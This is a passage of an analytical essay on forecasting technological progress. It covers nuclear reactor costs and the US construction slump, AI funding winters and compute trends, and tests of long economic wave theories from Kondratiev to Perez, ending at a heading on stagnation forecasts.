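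*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compared 349 reactors in seven countries to find out whether reactors always become more expensive. It used overnight costs, meaning what a plant would cost if builders finished it overnight and paid no interest. Costs rose much less in many other countries than in the United States, and in South Korea they fell continuously. Breakthrough Institute researchers point out that South Korea began by importing large reactors, and that a single utility designs, builds, owns and runs the country's plants.

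In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) object that overnight costs hide the expense of long delays. They also distrust two of the data sets. The French figures leave out €10 billion of engineering and other costs, and with full interest the total would be €106 billion instead of €73 billion. The South Korean figures come from the country's nuclear utility, and no independent auditor has checked them. South Korea is the only one of the seven countries where costs fell in the modern era.

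In the American Nuclear Society's *A Conversation with Jessica Lovering*, Lovering denies that the study picked only countries with good stories, noting that it also shows rising costs in the United States, Germany, Canada and Japan. In *Apples and oranges*, Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) add that critics confused changes in actual costs with the gap between estimated and final costs.

Overnight cost, which excludes interest, is a reasonable measure of whether reactors became harder to build, but a utility deciding whether to order one also has to pay the interest. Costs usually rose after 1970, as Koomey and colleagues argue, though the American increase was unusually large, as Lovering and her co-authors point out. Countries with similar reactors had very different cost trends, so conditions outside the technology clearly mattered.

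Public mood doesn't explain the differences between countries well. France, West Germany and Britain had rising costs and delays without an accident like Three Mile Island. According to *The Accident Heard Around the World*, published in Resources, that accident hardly changed opinion in Japan or West Germany and may even have reduced opposition in France. Plant ownership, financing and regulation are more likely explanations.

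### Opinion polls

National opinion turned against nuclear power only after orders had collapsed. According to Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, Harris polls found three supporters for every opponent in the mid-1970s and still two for every opponent in October 1978. A 1976 poll by another firm, cited in HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, found a narrower lead, with 48 percent in favour of building more plants and 31 percent against. Anyone forecasting construction from these polls would have expected it to continue.

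People were less supportive when pollsters asked about a plant in their own area. In October 1978, Harris found a strong majority against a local plant for the first time, by 56 to 35 percent. Local opinion is arguably a better indicator, since every reactor needs a site, but this majority appeared more than three years after reactor orders collapsed.

The accident cut supporters' lead over opponents of building more plants from 26 percentage points to 1, but the lead was back to 12 by January 1980. Opposition grew stronger later in the 1980s. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, the sociologist Eugene Rosa analysed 26 years of polls, linked much of this shift to the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe, and found that the 1986 Chernobyl disaster had little effect. In *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, however, Rosa writes that Chernobyl crystallised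 the opposition. Either way, the stronger opposition came too late to explain the fall in orders.

National polls may miss the people who matter, because a determined minority can delay a plant in court while most of the country supports it. Environmental opposition began in the 1960s, which is consistent with this. If polls do miss these people, a forecaster should watch lawsuits and state laws, because national mood would be misleading.

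Public opposition could be decisive where governments put nuclear power to a vote. Austrians voted to ban it in 1978, and Italy ended its nuclear programme after a referendum in 1987. Sweden also voted to phase out nuclear power, but didn't close any plants until about twenty years later.

Opposition may also have helped prolong the gap in American construction. Klee notes that electricity sales roughly doubled between 1979 and 2012, so weak demand can't explain all of the gap. By March 1999, 60 percent of Americans opposed building more plants and 26 percent were in favour. However, reactors were still expensive, and a 1978 law had opened electricity generation to competition, so investors rather than customers had to pay for cost overruns. Nobody has separated these effects well enough to say how much opposition lengthened the gap.

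### The revival of 2024 to 2026

Three closed American nuclear plants are preparing to reopen. Their owners had shut them largely because their electricity was too expensive (McDermott, 2026, *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand*). Microsoft has agreed to buy power for 20 years from the surviving reactor at Three Mile Island, now called the Crane Clean Energy Center, and Google has a long-term contract with Duane Arnold in Iowa. Both companies want the electricity for data centres and will pay a premium for it.

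Government played a larger role in the restart of the third plant, Palisades in Michigan. State officials encouraged its new owner to reopen it and provided money. The Biden administration approved a $1.5 billion loan in 2024, and the Trump administration continued to pay it out. *Nuclear Plant Restarts Show What Government Can Do With a Clear Mandate* (Larson, 2026) credits federal policy for all three restarts. The Department of Energy is lending the three plants up to $4.4 billion in total. Jack Spencer of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that such strong demand makes the loans unnecessary. Demand seems to have mattered more at the two plants with technology companies as customers, and policy more at Palisades.

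Public opinion of nuclear power has also improved. Brenan (2026), in *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear*, reports growing support. ecoAmerica's *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026) finds that support for research on new reactors is at its highest in nine years of surveys, and that worries about health, safety and waste have generally eased since 2018. Yet the three plants closed in 2019, 2020 and 2022, while those worries were easing.

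Public opinion of nuclear power may depend partly on the energy market. Gallup has found that support has tended to move with energy prices since 1994 and reached a record low in 2016, when oil was cheap. A shortage of electricity could therefore make reactors both more popular and more profitable. However, the AI data centres that would buy the power are unpopular. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that seven in ten Americans oppose having one in their area.

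None of the three reactors had restarted by mid-October 2026. Workers at Palisades began loading fuel in August but paused after a fuel assembly tilted. Palisades' contracts require it to be running by March 2027. Crane's owner hopes to restart it in 2027, and Duane Arnold should restart by early 2029. These projects bring decades-old reactors back into use, so they are evidence of renewed demand for nuclear power but not of faster technical progress.

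### Features that made reactors easy to stop

The slump in demand and the rise in interest rates affected every kind of power station, but utilities cancelled 100 reactors and only 39 fossil-fuel units. Reactors cost 30 to 100 percent more to build than coal plants and took longer, which left more time for a court, a regulator, a state government or a lender to force a change of plan. Reactors also had few buyers. Fewer than fifty utilities accounted for all 100 cancellations, so a change in a few companies' forecasts could remove a large share of the market.

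Building each reactor on its own site made it harder to learn from experience. Koomey and colleagues contrast this with solar panels, which factories produce in large numbers. Some utilities started construction with only 10 percent of the design finished, and then had to make expensive changes.

Work on technological restraint, meaning decisions to delay or abandon a technology, describes other cases that share only some of these features. Katja Grace, in a post on slowing down AI, writes that the world "barely pursues any technologies" and lists valuable ones that concerns about safety or ethics appear to have held back, including nuclear energy, human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria, and human cloning. Vaccine trials, like reactors, need official permission. But cloning needs neither a huge site nor ten years of construction, so small-scale technologies can also be restrained.

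Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of technology, also finds a diverse record of restraint, including technologies that people once thought inevitable. Neither collection shows how often a licence or a large site leads to restraint, because neither compares these cases with technologies that had the same features and went ahead anyway. Maas warns that researchers can easily overlook technologies that nobody deployed, or misinterpret why nobody did. The American reactors are a good example of the second mistake. The retreat from nuclear power began with utilities that had ordered more capacity than they needed, though it looks like a public decision.

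## Funding cuts in AI research from the 1970s to the 1990s

Early AI research, like the reactor business, depended on a few large customers. The biggest was DARPA, the American defence research agency, called ARPA until the early 1970s. According to historian Thomas Haigh's column *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* in Communications of the ACM, the agency reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, and most of the money went to MIT and Stanford. A few officials could therefore cut off funding to much of the field.

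Popular histories describe two AI winters, periods when funding for AI research and interest in it fell sharply after disappointed hopes. They are usually dated 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 1993. If funding sets the pace of AI progress, progress should have slowed during or soon after those years, and a forecaster watching the budgets should have been able to predict the slowdown.

### The Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report

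In 1969, amid opposition to the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which allowed the Department of Defense to fund basic research only if it had a "direct and apparent" military use. This first pressure on AI funding had little to do with how well AI worked. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports that DARPA's AI money for MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon did not fall by much. However, DARPA's managers now wanted interim reports and tangible results.

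Speech research lost funding. In 1971 DARPA began spending $3 million a year on developing programs that could understand continuous speech, with five years of funding and a further five planned. HARPY, a program from Carnegie Mellon, came close to the original targets and may have beaten them, but nobody had agreed in advance how to run the tests. Some of DARPA's managers concluded that the project had failed, and the agency dropped the second phase, which would have cost $15 million at the same yearly rate.

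In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the mathematician Sir James Lighthill to review the field. He described his 1973 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, as a lay person's view after two months of reading and talking to researchers. He approved of practical automation and computer models of the brain, but saw little value in work, such as building robots, that was meant to join them into a general science of machine intelligence.

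One of his objections was technical. In automatic theorem proving, he argued, the number of possibilities to search grows so quickly that it cancels the benefit of faster computers. If a program has ten options at every step, a computer that is 1,000 times faster can look only three steps further ahead in the same time.

Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, examined Lighthill's papers and found that the council had steered him at the start. Haigh goes further and writes that the council wanted a reason to withdraw funding from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, Britain's most important AI centre. The government then ended support for AI research at most British universities.

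The Lighthill report's influence in the United States is disputed. After it appeared, the Department of Defense set up its own panel, and DARPA moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute. But the National Research Council also cites the AI researcher Saul Amarel, who maintained that the report had no effect on the United States.

### A growing field in the 1970s

Haigh thinks the first AI winter never happened. He points out that membership of SIGART, the AI group within the main American society for computer scientists, grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, when the winter was supposedly at its worst. The society as a whole grew by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978. References to artificial intelligence in English books also rose through the 1970s.

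These membership figures show that interest in AI did not collapse. They don't measure research budgets, since joining a society costs little, and a growing membership doesn't mean that the programs were getting better. Haigh suggests that funding cuts hit the famous laboratories hardest, and that their researchers were also the people most likely to write memoirs. A forecaster who relied on those researchers' mood would have misjudged the field as a whole.

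### Boom and bust in the 1980s

The next boom came from expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The best-known, XCON, started with 480 rules and turned customers' orders into working computer configurations for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year.

*How the AI Boom Went Bust*, also by Haigh and published in Communications of the ACM, explains how fear of Japanese competition led governments to fund AI. One aim of Japan's Fifth Generation project was to build computers that people could address in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who co-founded three AI companies, warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. Britain responded with the Alvey programme. DARPA announced its Strategic Computing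 Initiative in 1983 and committed $1 billion to it over ten years. The initiative's goals included a self-driving army vehicle.

The National Research Council gives total federal spending on AI research for five years of this period.

| Year | Federal AI funding, including Strategic Computing |
|---|---|
| 1984 | $106 million |
| 1985 | $157 million |
| 1986 | $252 million |
| 1987 | $257 million |
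| 1988 | $274 million |

Some researchers were already nervous in 1984. At a conference panel that year, published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott described a worst case for the next five years. Strategic Computing would collapse because its vehicles failed to roll, the Fifth Generation would make no progress, every start-up would fail, and nobody would be able to get money for anything connected with AI. He called this an "AI Winter" but didn't think that it, or even a milder version, was very likely.

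The market for Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run the main programming language for AI, collapsed in 1987 after ordinary workstations from firms such as Sun Microsystems caught up with them. DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of that year. Companies found that they had to hire new experts to maintain software meant to replace experts, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems. Investors stopped backing AI start-ups. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh reports that attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell sharply, and reached its lowest point around 1999.

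Most people in the industry knew of the AI bust before total federal funding for the field fell. That funding was still rising in 1988, two years after attendance had peaked and a year after the Lisp machine market had disappeared, although DARPA cut its spending on basic AI research that year from $44 million to $36 million. DARPA's information sciences budget, which included basic AI research, then shrank from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

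The panel's forecasts were mixed. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected government funding to continue, which was correct for about four years. Roger Schank of Yale did better. He pointed out that large companies were setting up AI groups faster than universities could train people to staff them. Because of this shortage, he predicted that the groups would disappoint and that company presidents would complain to the top of the Defense Department. But his forecast was about money and reputation, and he gave no estimate of what AI would be able to do by any date.

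### What researchers produced in the lean years

Several of the methods behind modern AI date from the winters or the years around them.

| Method | Date | Where the work took place |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical speech recognition | 1970s and 1980s | Carnegie Mellon, then IBM |
| Backpropagation | 1986 | Universities, partly in psychology |
| Long short-term memory (LSTM) | 1997 | Technical University of Munich |
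| Convolutional networks (LeNet-5) | 1998 | AT&T |

Three of these concern neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units. Backpropagation calculates how much each connection contributed to an error, which lets networks with several layers learn. Convolutional networks look for the same small patterns everywhere in an image. LSTM networks can retain information over a long sequence, such as a sentence.

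David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their paper on backpropagation in the year that conference attendance peaked. The field as a whole was well funded, but their work came from a neglected part of it. Most of the boom's funding had gone to expert systems, and a leading textbook of 1983 dismissed learning from random networks in two sentences. Total AI funding was therefore a poor guide to the future of AI even when it was high, because most of it supported methods that later faded.

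Speech recognition research continued after DARPA ended its first programme in the mid-1970s. James and Janet Baker, who had worked on that programme at Carnegie Mellon, took their statistical approach to IBM. Researchers there trained programs on large amounts of text instead of writing grammar rules, and IBM didn't call this AI. DARPA resumed large-scale speech funding in 1984, and in 1997 the Bakers' company, Dragon Systems, released a program that took continuous dictation on a personal computer.

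Haigh thinks the second winter helped, because the loss of faith in expert systems made room for other ideas. Commercial use also continued. According to the National Research Council, the United States issued about 100 AI-related patents in 1985 and more than 900 in 1996, although looser rules on patenting algorithms account for part of the increase.

### Training compute from 1952 to 2022

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated how many calculations it took to train 123 well-known machine learning systems. The number doubled about every 21 months from 1952 to 2010, roughly in line with Moore's law, and about every six months from 2010 to 2022.

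The winters had no visible effect on this trend, but the trend is based on only 19 systems in 58 years, or about one every three years, so a five-year pause could easily go unnoticed. Sevilla and colleagues also chose systems that became influential, which leaves out research that stopped for lack of money.

The change around 2010 is much clearer. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend from 2010 would have expected training compute to grow by a factor of about 100 by 2022. At the rate Sevilla and colleagues found, it grew by a factor of tens of millions. The research group Epoch AI attributes most of the growth since 2010 to higher spending and a smaller part to better hardware. On this evidence, rising budgets changed the trend far more than the winters did. But spending largely rose after technical success. Haigh dates the investment frenzy to the period after 2012, when a neural network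 called AlexNet easily won an image-recognition competition.

### Did the cuts delay AI?

The roboticist Hans Moravec thought that funding cuts slowed AI research. He writes in *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) that AI researchers had access to computers costing $10 million in the mid-1960s, $1 million in the 1970s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $10,000 by the late 1980s. Computers became cheaper at about the same rate, so a typical AI program had the same power in 1990 as in 1960, about one million instructions per second. Then budgets per machine stopped falling, and by 1997 personal computers offered over 100 million instructions per second.

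Moravec doesn't say how long the delay was, but his figures imply about ten years. A $10 million computer in the late 1980s would have been very roughly 1,000 times as powerful as a $10,000 workstation. That is ten doublings, and computing power per dollar was doubling about once a year in the 1990s. Researchers with 1960s budgets would therefore have had the computers of the late 1990s in the late 1980s.

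Federal AI funding more than doubled between 1984 and 1988, while the price of the machine Moravec treated as typical for AI research fell from $100,000 to $10,000. The typical machine became cheaper partly because the field was growing and each researcher could have a computer instead of sharing one. In an exchange with Moravec, the economist Robin Hanson made the related objection that, if the typical researcher's computer sets the pace, one could speed up AI by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest (Moravec and Hanson 1998).

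Others think the cuts followed technical failure and so gave forecasters no new information. The bust of the late 1980s fits this view well. Expert systems broke down outside narrow subjects and cost too much to maintain, and users knew this before the federal budget fell. In the 1970s, researchers had also found that many of their central problems were hard in a mathematical sense, so no shortcut was likely to solve them in general.

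Attention to these problems would have improved a forecast. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that machines would be able to do any human job in an organisation in "much less than 25 years". Lighthill's pessimism was a better guide to the decade after his report. In a 1986 interview he said that AI had developed very much as he had forecast. But a forecaster could have used his technical argument without knowing about the council's funding decisions.

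The early American cuts fit this explanation less well. The Mansfield Amendment was a reaction to the Vietnam War, and DARPA dropped a speech programme that had produced one of the first versions of the method that eventually worked. A cut shows what officials believed about a technology, and they may have been wrong.

A third explanation is that progress depended on faster computers, which were developed for other markets, so the cuts mattered little. At IBM in the late 1970s, the Bakers' program took about an hour to decode one sentence. If the sentence took five seconds to say, real-time recognition required a computer about 700 times faster. With computer speed doubling every 18 to 24 months, such a computer was 14 to 19 years away, whatever DARPA decided. Dragon released its 1997 program near the end of that period, but the program ran on a much cheaper machine, so better software must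 also have helped.

The neural networks of the 1990s support the same conclusion. Epoch AI estimates that training the 1997 LSTM network took 32 trillion calculations. If one calculation takes one instruction, which is only roughly true, the computer Moravec treats as typical of 1990 would have needed a year for one training run, while a personal computer of 1997 could have finished in under four days. AlexNet later ran on graphics chips, which had become cheap because people bought them to play video games.

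This explanation fits the period from 1987 to 2010 best, but it ignores how few researchers worked on neural networks. In 2009 Hinton and two students took a few months to match a speech recogniser that Microsoft had worked on for more than a decade. The computers they used were available to others too. If more people had been working on neural networks, somebody might have done it a few years earlier, so neglect of the field probably delayed progress, though likely by much less than ten years.

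### Evidence that would settle it

Programmers could test how much hardware mattered by running modern AI methods on computers from 1990, and methods from 1990 on modern computers. If the modern methods worked well on the old computers, the field had lacked ideas, which more researchers might have found sooner. If the old methods worked well with modern computers and enough data, funding for AI itself mattered less.

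Historians could use the Mansfield Amendment to measure the effect of funding cuts, because its cause was political. They could compare laboratories that relied on military money in 1969 with equally good ones that didn't, much as economists compared counties with and without bank closures in the Depression. They would need each laboratory's budget and a common measure of results, but such measures are scarce before the mid-1980s, when DARPA began to set standard tests for its speech researchers.

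Computer chess is an exception, with ratings going back to the 1950s. According to Moravec, the best programs rose steadily from about 800 points in 1956, the level of a complete beginner, to over 2,700 in 1997, the level of the world champion. Neither winter interrupted this rise. But chess had prestige, and large computer companies paid for special machines to play it. Its record therefore shows that AI could keep improving through the winters where money and hardware kept coming, but it isn't evidence about areas that lost that support.

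### Predictions of another winter since 2018

People have continued to look for signs of a third winter. In December 2019 the AI researcher Eric Jang posted *Selected Quotes from "The Dark Ages of AI Panel Discussion"* on his blog and wrote that the 1984 remarks described the feelings of many AI researchers in 2019. He gave no forecast, but the comparison suggested that the field was once again uneasy before a fall. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* recalls the earlier collapses and describes the previous two decades as a time of almost unrivalled optimism about AI. If both unease and optimism can be read as signs of a coming winter, the field's mood is not much use for forecasting one unless somebody specifies beforehand which mood counts.

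Other predictions used investment or compute. Sevilla and colleagues discuss a 2021 post by Alex Lyzhov, who argued that growth in training compute had stalled. GPT-3, the largest system of 2020, had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as the game-playing program AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017. In January 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser concluded that the growth was unsustainable because of costs, chip supplies and engineering problems, and that a slowdown might already have begun. The LessWrong commenter who thought AI funding had levelled off had made a similar point in 2021.

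No AI winter had followed these warnings by 2025. OpenAI's research compute and the time horizons that METR measures both kept growing exponentially. McDermott had given his scenario five years, but most of the warnings gave no date, so their defenders can still say that the winter is late.

Lyzhov was right that growth in the largest systems had paused, but he had data on only a few of them. With a larger sample, Sevilla and colleagues found that compute for the largest systems doubled about every ten months from late 2015 to 2022. Simple extrapolation had instead overestimated growth. In 2018 two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, found that training compute had been doubling every 3.4 months. Extending that trend for four years would have meant an increase of about 18,000 times, while doubling every ten months gives about 28 times.

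## Theories of long economic waves and forecasts of stagnation

People who predict a third AI winter assume that one field of research will repeat its past. Long-wave theorists similarly assume that growth and innovation across whole economies rise and fall in a cycle of about fifty years. A regular cycle would solve the biggest problem in forecasting technology from the economic climate, which is that forecasters don't know the future climate. Writers on stagnation, by contrast, think progress has already slowed, and they set no date for its recovery.

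### Kondratiev, Schumpeter and Mensch

The Russian economist Nikolai Kondratiev proposed long waves in the 1920s after studying prices, interest rates, foreign trade and the output of coal and iron, mainly in England, France and the United States. He dated the upswings from about 1790 to the 1810s, from the late 1840s to the early 1870s, and from the 1890s to the First World War. Production usually keeps growing during a downswing, but more slowly.

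Kondratiev found the waves by fitting a long-term trend to each series and smoothing the deviations from it. Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, points out that this method can produce almost any long cycle, depending on the trend chosen. Suppose output grows by 2 percent a year for 25 years and by 4 percent a year for the next 25. A single exponential trend fitted to all 50 years will lie below output at the start, above it in the middle and below it at the end. The deviations look like a wave, although the growth rate changed only once. Korotayev and Tsirel (2010), in *A Spectral Analysis of World GDP Dynamics*, write that the pattern disappeared after the Second World War in prices, where the evidence had been best.

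Kondratiev had noticed that people make many important inventions during a downswing but mostly apply them on a large scale in the next upswing. The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter put innovation at the centre of his theory in *Business Cycles* (1939). A radical innovation, such as the railway, earns high profits for the first firms to use it. Other firms copy them, investment rises and the economy expands. Competition then erodes the profits, older firms close, and growth slows until another innovation appears.

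Schumpeter wrote that the length of an economic wave would depend on the innovation behind it, the industries that responded and the state of finance. Silverberg shows that later writers were wrong to credit him with a regular interval of about fifty years between clusters of major innovations. Waves of varying length make his theory more believable but less useful to forecasters, who would have to know the next big innovation before they could date the next upswing. In 1940 the economist Simon Kuznets objected that innovations spread at such different speeds that their effects would blur together.

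Gerhard Mensch, a German economist, argued in 1975 that depressions trigger basic innovations, the kind that create new industries. He defined an innovation as the first practical use of an invention. In good times, he reasoned, firms earn enough from existing products and leave new inventions unused. When profits fall in a depression, they have to take more risks. As evidence, Mensch showed that innovations bunch together in time more than inventions do.

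Critics replied that Mensch took his data from a book whose inventions were never meant to be a representative sample. Evidence from the United States in the 1930s supports him only in part, since large manufacturers expanded their research during the slump while independent inventors patented less where banks failed. Silverberg suggests that radical innovations and small improvements may behave differently. Most patents cover small improvements, which tend to follow demand, so a fall in patents does not necessarily contradict Mensch.

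### Perez's installation, crash and deployment

Carlota Perez, a British-Venezuelan scholar of innovation, connects the waves with finance and government. In *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages*, Perez (2012) describes five technological revolutions since 1771. Each starts with an installation period of two or three decades, in which investors pour money into the new technology and its infrastructure, inequality grows, and speculation ends in a crash. If governments then restrain finance and widen markets, a deployment period of similar length follows. The technology spreads through the whole economy, and most people benefit. Perez calls these deployment periods golden ages.

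The dates in the table are hers. The last column gives the time until the next revolution began.

| Revolution | Start | Crash and recession | Golden age | Years to next start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | 1771 | 1793–97 | Great British leap | 58 |
| Steam and railways | 1829 | 1848–50 | Victorian boom | 46 |
| Steel and heavy engineering | 1875 | 1890–95 | Belle Époque | 33 |
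| Oil, cars and mass production | 1908 | 1929–43 (US) | Post-war boom | 63 |
| Information technology | 1971 | From 2007 | None yet | None yet |

The gaps average 50 years but range from 33 to 63. Someone who applied that range in 1971 would have expected the next revolution between 2004 and 2034.

Perez's forecasts of the turn to deployment have slipped repeatedly. In 2012 she wrote that after the crashes of 2001 and 2007–08 the pendulum was "ready to swing back". In 2017, strategy+business' *Are We on the Verge of a New Golden Age* used her theory to suggest that the malaise since 2007 might be about to end. By 2022 she was explaining why the golden age was late. Her reasons, according to Digital Economy Dispatch's *Why is Digital Transformation Taking So Long?* (2022), included the difficulty of changing mental work, the global scale of the change and, above all, investors who preferred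 assets such as cryptocurrencies to production. In August 2025 she told the Irish Times (*Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI*, 2025) that she had never seen a golden age arrive without a crash, although by her own earlier account that crash had already happened.

Perez answers this in *A Conversation with Carlota Perez* (Lebdioui 2025). She denies that technology determines what society does with it, and blames governments for rescuing finance after 2000 and 2008 instead of reforming it. Her criticism may be fair, but if the golden age can be delayed for as long as governments fail to act, the theory cannot predict when it will come, and no length of delay can prove the theory wrong.

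Broader evidence supports her prediction of a crash. Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, report on about 200 technology booms that needed a large physical build-out. Three in four ended in a bust, with share prices falling by a median of 58 percent within three years of their peak. AI relies on outside money, much of it debt, as the booms that went bust did, but unlike them it has paying customers. Warren and Gildea estimate that AI infrastructure earns 143 percent of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. Labia (2026), in *Take shelter! The wave of AI mania is about to break*, is more certain of a collapse, citing record borrowing, soaring valuations and rising interest rates.

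Even a correct forecast of a crash would be little help in predicting the pace of progress. Warren and Gildea's list of busts includes both Britain's railway crash of 1848, which came just before the Victorian boom, and the American nuclear power bust of the 1970s, after which construction stopped for decades.

### Perez on AI

*What Is AI's Place in History?* (Perez, 2024) argues that AI is a revolutionary technology but not a new technological revolution. Perez reserves that term for a group of connected technologies, usually with a cheap new input and a new infrastructure, that together transform the economy. In her view, AI belongs to the revolution that began with the microprocessor in 1971, because it depends on the internet, which depends on powerful chips.

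Perez compares AI to plastics, which arrived in the middle of the mass-production revolution. Synthetic materials entered every industry from textiles to construction, made many skills obsolete and ruined the economies of several countries that exported natural materials. But they were still an extension of an economy built on oil, just as electricity depended on cheap steel for its equipment and cables. She allows that AI might help start a sixth revolution, perhaps in combination with biotechnology and new materials.

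The classification matters for policy because Perez thinks governments should leave room for experiments early in a revolution and steer the technology towards social goals in the middle. It matters much less for forecasting AI itself, because under her definition no single technology counts as a revolution, however capable it becomes. Steel also began as an addition to the railway age before it became the basis of the next revolution, so on her account an observer in the middle of a revolution may not be able to tell whether a new technology extends that revolution or will start the next one.

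### Placing the 2020s

Wave theories differ on the present decade. *Which Countries Generate Kondratieff Waves in Global GDP Growth Rate Dynamics* dates the latest downswing from 2007–08 and gives no end date. If the downswing lasts half of a 52-year wave, it should end around 2034.

Korotayev and Tsirel considered that reading in 2010 but also offered a more hopeful one, in which the financial crisis was only a dip between two peaks. In that case, a new upswing would begin in 2011 or 2012 and peak between 2018 and 2020. *The Recent Global Crisis under the Light of the Long Wave Theory* also forecast a decade of worldwide expansion. The predicted peak coincided with the pandemic recession of 2020. A pandemic can upset any economic forecast, but one based on a fixed timetable has no way to allow for such an event.

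According to Mensch's theory, the years after 2008 should have favored basic innovations, and deep learning did take off in 2012. But he expected companies to turn to neglected inventions because their old business had failed, and the companies that invested most in deep learning, such as Google, were highly profitable. Schumpeter would probably have seen AI as a radical innovation attracting a swarm of imitators. This describes the 2020s well but doesn't predict when the boom will end. Perez places the 2020s between installation and deployment, where, by her theory, the economy has been since at least 2008.

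Korotayev and Tsirel's comments on technology were less accurate than the dates they forecast. They wrote that the information age was "about to exhaust its reserves of fast growth" and saw more hope in electric and hybrid cars. Two years later, the neural network AlexNet won an image-recognition competition and helped start the deep learning boom.

### Testing innovations for a fifty-year cycle

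To test whether basic innovations cluster, researchers count how many appeared each year and compare the counts with what chance would produce. They usually model chance as a Poisson process, in which innovations arrive independently at some average rate. Such a process is less even than people expect. If innovations average one a year, or ten a decade, about one decade in four will have either six or fewer or fourteen or more, and a historian could easily mistake this variation for clustering.

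Some earlier tests divided history into supposed upswings and downswings and compared the number of innovations in each. Silverberg objects that this can pick out periods that were busy or quiet by chance. Other studies used statistical tests that assume a bell curve, which doesn't suit small counts.

Silverberg and Verspagen (2003), in *Breaking the waves*, combined several earlier lists of innovations, counted each innovation once and used its earliest date. They allowed for the fact that innovations became more frequent over time, and asked whether the counts still varied more than chance allows. In a Poisson process the variance, a measure of spread, equals the mean. The alternative they fitted, called a negative binomial model, allows extra spread:

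variance = mean + *α* × mean²

If *α* is zero, innovations arrive independently. If it is above zero, the number of innovations per year varies more than it would in a Poisson process.

The model with extra spread fitted better, so the innovations cluster. But Silverberg and Verspagen found no regular interval between clusters, and no sign that one busy period helped cause another. A forecaster can therefore expect some periods to produce many more innovations than others, but cannot predict which.

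The lists of innovations are a weakness. Experts chose most of the entries, and people disagree about when to date an innovation, since its patent, prototype and first sale may be many years apart. Counting innovations also gives a minor product the same weight as the railway.

de Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, reached a different result with data for 1764 to 1976. They fitted regular waves to the counts and found cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. None of these is a fifty-year cycle, and the longest fits into the data only three and a half times. Five overlapping waves can also follow a great many irregular series. Their result is a reason to keep looking for patterns, but it offers little support for Kondratiev's timetable.

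### Testing world output for a fifty-year cycle

Korotayev and Tsirel used spectral analysis to look for waves in the growth of world output from 1871 to 2007. This method treats a series as a sum of regular waves of different lengths and estimates how much of the variation each explains. They found a wave of about 52 years in the original data, but it explained only about 5 percent of the variation and was not statistically significant. The world wars and the Depression had caused much larger swings.

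Korotayev and Tsirel then replaced the figures for 1914 to 1946 with a constant, using the average growth rate of those years (1.5 percent) in one version and the average for the whole period (3.2 percent) in another. The 52-year wave became much clearer, with a significance level of 6 to 7 percent, which narrowly misses the usual 5 percent threshold. They also found a wave of about 17 years. Because three of these fit into 52 years, they treated the two waves as parts of a single pattern. The two waves had a combined significance level of 4 to 5 percent.

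This is weak support for long waves. The result passes the threshold only with a quarter of the data removed and two waves combined, and the removed years include the most violent economic changes on record. Leaving out a world war is defensible when looking for an underlying rhythm, but less so when forecasting, because forecasters can't exclude future wars.

Korotayev and Tsirel also compared average growth in each phase. One of their two sets of dates gives the following figures.

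| Phase | Years | World growth, percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Second downswing | 1876–1894 | 1.68 |
| Third upswing | 1895–1913 | 2.57 |
| Third downswing | 1914–1946 | 1.50 |
| Fourth upswing | 1947–1973 | 4.84 |
| Fourth downswing | 1974–1991 | 3.05 |
| Fifth upswing | 1992–2007 | 3.49 |

Growth rose and fell in the expected order, but the phases lasted from 16 to 33 years, and the economy grew faster in the fourth downswing than in the third upswing. The scholars who set the boundaries between phases also already knew roughly when growth had been fast or slow.

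The underlying difficulty is that the data contain too few waves. The 137 years cover about 2.6 waves of 52 years, or only two if 1914 to 1946 is excluded. *Wavelet Estimation of Kondratieff Waves* notes the same objection, that there are too few observations for a rigorous spectral test. Ten full waves would require more than 500 years of annual figures, and reliable world figures don't go back nearly that far. New evidence accumulates very slowly because each wave takes half a century.

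Long economic swings can occur without a regular cycle. Silverberg and a colleague built computer models in which innovations arrived at random and at a constant average rate. The simulated economies still had large swings lasting 40 to 60 years, because firms took time to invest in each innovation and replace old equipment. Silverberg suspects that researchers keep finding fifty-year waves partly because their records are too short to show longer ones.

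A forecaster who believed in the wave would still gain little from it. Korotayev and Tsirel estimate that the wave raises or lowers annual world economic growth by at most half a percentage point, and world growth is only loosely related to the progress of any one technology.

### Forecasts of stagnation

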